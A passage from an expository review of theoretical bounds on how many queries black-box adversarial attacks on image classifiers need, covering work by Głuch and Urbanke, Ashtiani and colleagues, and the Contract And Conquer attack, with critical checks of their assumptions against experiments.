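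The proof uses two caps in nearly perpendicular directions. Many inputs are within reach of either cap but not of their overlap. The rule has to send each of these inputs to one cap or the other, so it can't be nearly optimal for both. In high dimensions almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so each rule works for only an exponentially small share of caps. Taking the logarithm gives a bound proportional to d.

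An attacker can also succeed with a number of queries proportional to d. Głuch and Urbanke's attack labels random points on both spheres, averages the ones the classifier gets wrong, and pushes every input in the direction of that average. By a rough calculation, the attack needs about 29d queries to reach half the best success.

Combining this setting with the sign estimate gives an attack that needs fewer queries. The attacker finds one error, which takes about 200 random queries, then moves to the edge of the error region and estimates the direction of the cap from labels there. To reach half the best success rate, the attacker needs an estimate whose cosine with the true direction is about 0.71, which takes roughly 0.8d queries.

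The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on the perturbation budget. With ten times the budget, a cosine of 0.1 is enough for half the best success, and the estimate takes only about 0.016d queries, or about 2,400 for d = 150,528.

Głuch and Urbanke studied caps as a stand-in for quadratic networks, whose hidden units square their inputs. The decision boundary of such a network is an ellipsoid, so the network's errors have a more complicated shape than a cap. They conjecture that this makes the network at least as hard to attack. Their conclusion lists a lower bound proportional to d for quadratic networks, but they prove it only for a single cap.

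The results for several caps depend on a further conjecture. If it is true, independently placed caps also require at least a number of queries proportional to d, but the lower bound for k caps in fixed relative positions is only d/k, up to a constant. This bound is almost uninformative when k is close to d. About d² queries are expected to be enough for an attack on a quadratic network, because an ellipsoid has about that many parameters.

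### Why attacks on images can still be cheap

Attackers on image classifiers can send new queries for each picture instead of committing to one rule for all pictures, so they need to explore only the classifier's behaviour near that picture. In the nearest-neighbour example, an attacker with a single input has to look for errors only within z/10 of it, and the number of queries this takes doesn't grow with m.

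The two ways of counting also differ, since SimBA's average of 1,665 queries is for one picture. Attacking 90 pictures takes about 150,000 queries, or roughly d, so SimBA's results would be consistent with an ImageNet network having a query complexity of d.

The lower bound is probably also very small for image networks, because separately trained networks share adversarial directions. If one fixed rule works against a quarter of the networks that a training procedure produces, the bound is less than two queries. Some universal vectors fooled networks they weren't made for on more than half of all photographs, so without querying the network under attack, they did at least half as well as the best possible attack.

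Głuch and Urbanke also prove a bound that improves with accuracy. Suppose that no input near the data is more likely to be misclassified, over random training sets, than the overall error rate. The attacker then needs at least

log₂(best success rate / (3 × error rate))

queries. For a quadratic network with 500 inputs, an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ and a best success rate of one half, that is about 64 queries. For a classifier that gets 20 per cent of pictures wrong, it is less than one. The assumption is also doubtful for image networks, since an adversarial example that fools most of them is an input near the data that most of them get wrong.

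Głuch and Urbanke describe a defence that makes any classifier harder to predict by adding randomness, while at most doubling its error rate. If the classes are a distance D apart, the attacker then needs at least D/(ε√d) queries, up to a constant factor.

This defence protects only against tiny perturbations. Suppose D is 38.8, a tenth of the distance between an all-black picture and an all-white one, and the constant is 1. For an ImageNet picture, the defence then guarantees that an attacker needs 1,000 queries only for perturbations shorter than 0.0001. Changing one colour value by a single step out of 255 produces a perturbation of length 0.004.

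### Attackers who must never miss

Ashtiani and colleagues set a harder task, in which the attacker receives a list of inputs and has to find an adversarial example for every input that has one. They call an attacker perfect if it always succeeds, and efficient if its number of queries grows at most linearly with the length of the list.

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on how one measures the perturbation budget, even for a straight decision boundary in the plane. If the two coordinates may change by a total of 1, the allowed perturbations form a diamond. A line that separates any part of the diamond from the centre also separates at least one corner, so the attacker only needs to query the four corners.

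With a Euclidean budget, the allowed perturbations form a disc instead of a diamond, and a line can cut off a sliver of the disc that contains none of the queried points. Ashtiani and colleagues show that no fixed number of queries is enough to determine which inputs are vulnerable in this case. If the attacker may exceed the radius by up to 1 per cent, 23 queries at the corners of a polygon around the disc are enough.

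Tolerance doesn't always help. Suppose a classifier answers 1 at a single unknown point and 0 everywhere else. Every input close to that point has an adversarial example, but the attacker can find it only by guessing the exact point.

Their main theorem applies when there is a perfect, efficient attacker whose queries are all allowed perturbations of the inputs on the list. In that case, for many classes of classifiers, a learner can find a robust classifier from not many more examples than ordinary learning takes, provided the class contains one.

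The proof adds the attacker's queries to the training examples. If two classifiers answer all of these queries identically, the attacker reaches the same conclusions about both, so ordinary learning on the enlarged set also gives robustness. Therefore, if robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning, no such attacker exists. This result doesn't rule out attacks like SimBA, which can be dangerous even if they miss some vulnerable pictures.

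### An attack with a proof of success

*Contract And Conquer*, by Chistyakova and Pautov, guarantees success against an unknown classifier within a bounded number of rounds, if certain assumptions hold. It works even if the attacker sees only labels. For each picture, the attacker does the following:

1. Query the target on 300 pictures, the original and the 299 closest to it in a random sample of 10,000, and train a small substitute network to reproduce the answers.
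2. Run a white-box attack on the substitute, within a maximum-norm distance δ of the original.
3. Query the target on the result, and stop if it gives the same wrong label as the substitute.
4. Otherwise, add the result and the target's answer to the training examples, retrain the substitute, and attack it again in a smaller region around that result.

The radius of the new region is t times the distance between the last two results, with t = 0.99 in the experiments. The proof makes three main assumptions:

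- The substitute reproduces the target's answer on every training example, and its output for that label exceeds every other output by more than 2h.
- The substitute's outputs change by at most G per unit of maximum-norm distance.
- The white-box attack fools the substitute in every round, however small the region has become.

The attack then succeeds within about ln(Gδ/h) / ln(1/t) rounds. If Gδ/h = 100, that is about 460 rounds.

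The proof relies on two successive results eventually being less than h/G apart. The substitute must then give both the same label, because its outputs can't change enough over that distance to overturn a lead of 2h. The target gave the earlier result this label too, since that result is now a training example for the substitute. But the label is wrong, because the later result fools the substitute, so the target had already mislabeled the earlier result.

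The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which can hold only if the target has an adversarial example within δ of the picture. If the target is correct everywhere within that distance, every result the attacker adds to the training examples has the correct label. Once the region is small enough, the substitute is correct throughout it and the white-box attack fails. Chistyakova and Pautov say one can verify the assumption in practice, but an attacker can do so only by running the attack. They plan to reduce the method's reliance on it in future work.

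In the label-only ImageNet experiments, the attack fooled a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on all 100 test pictures, using about 490 queries per picture. The perturbations had average maximum-norm sizes of 0.153 and 0.165, so at least some exceeded the limit of δ = 0.125 covered by the proof.

The 500-query limit also allowed only about 20 rounds, because the attacker tried ten candidates in each. For 20 rounds, the formula requires Gδ/h to be at most about 1.2, and the ratio can't be below 1 if the substitute is vulnerable. The proof is therefore unlikely to explain even this attack's results.

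The result is more relevant to transfer attacks than to SimBA or HopSkipJump, because it shows how an attacker can use failed attempts to improve a substitute model. It doesn't explain the efficiency of SimBA or HopSkipJump, since those attacks don't train a substitute and the number of rounds in the proof doesn't depend on how well any subspace aligns with the target's gradient.
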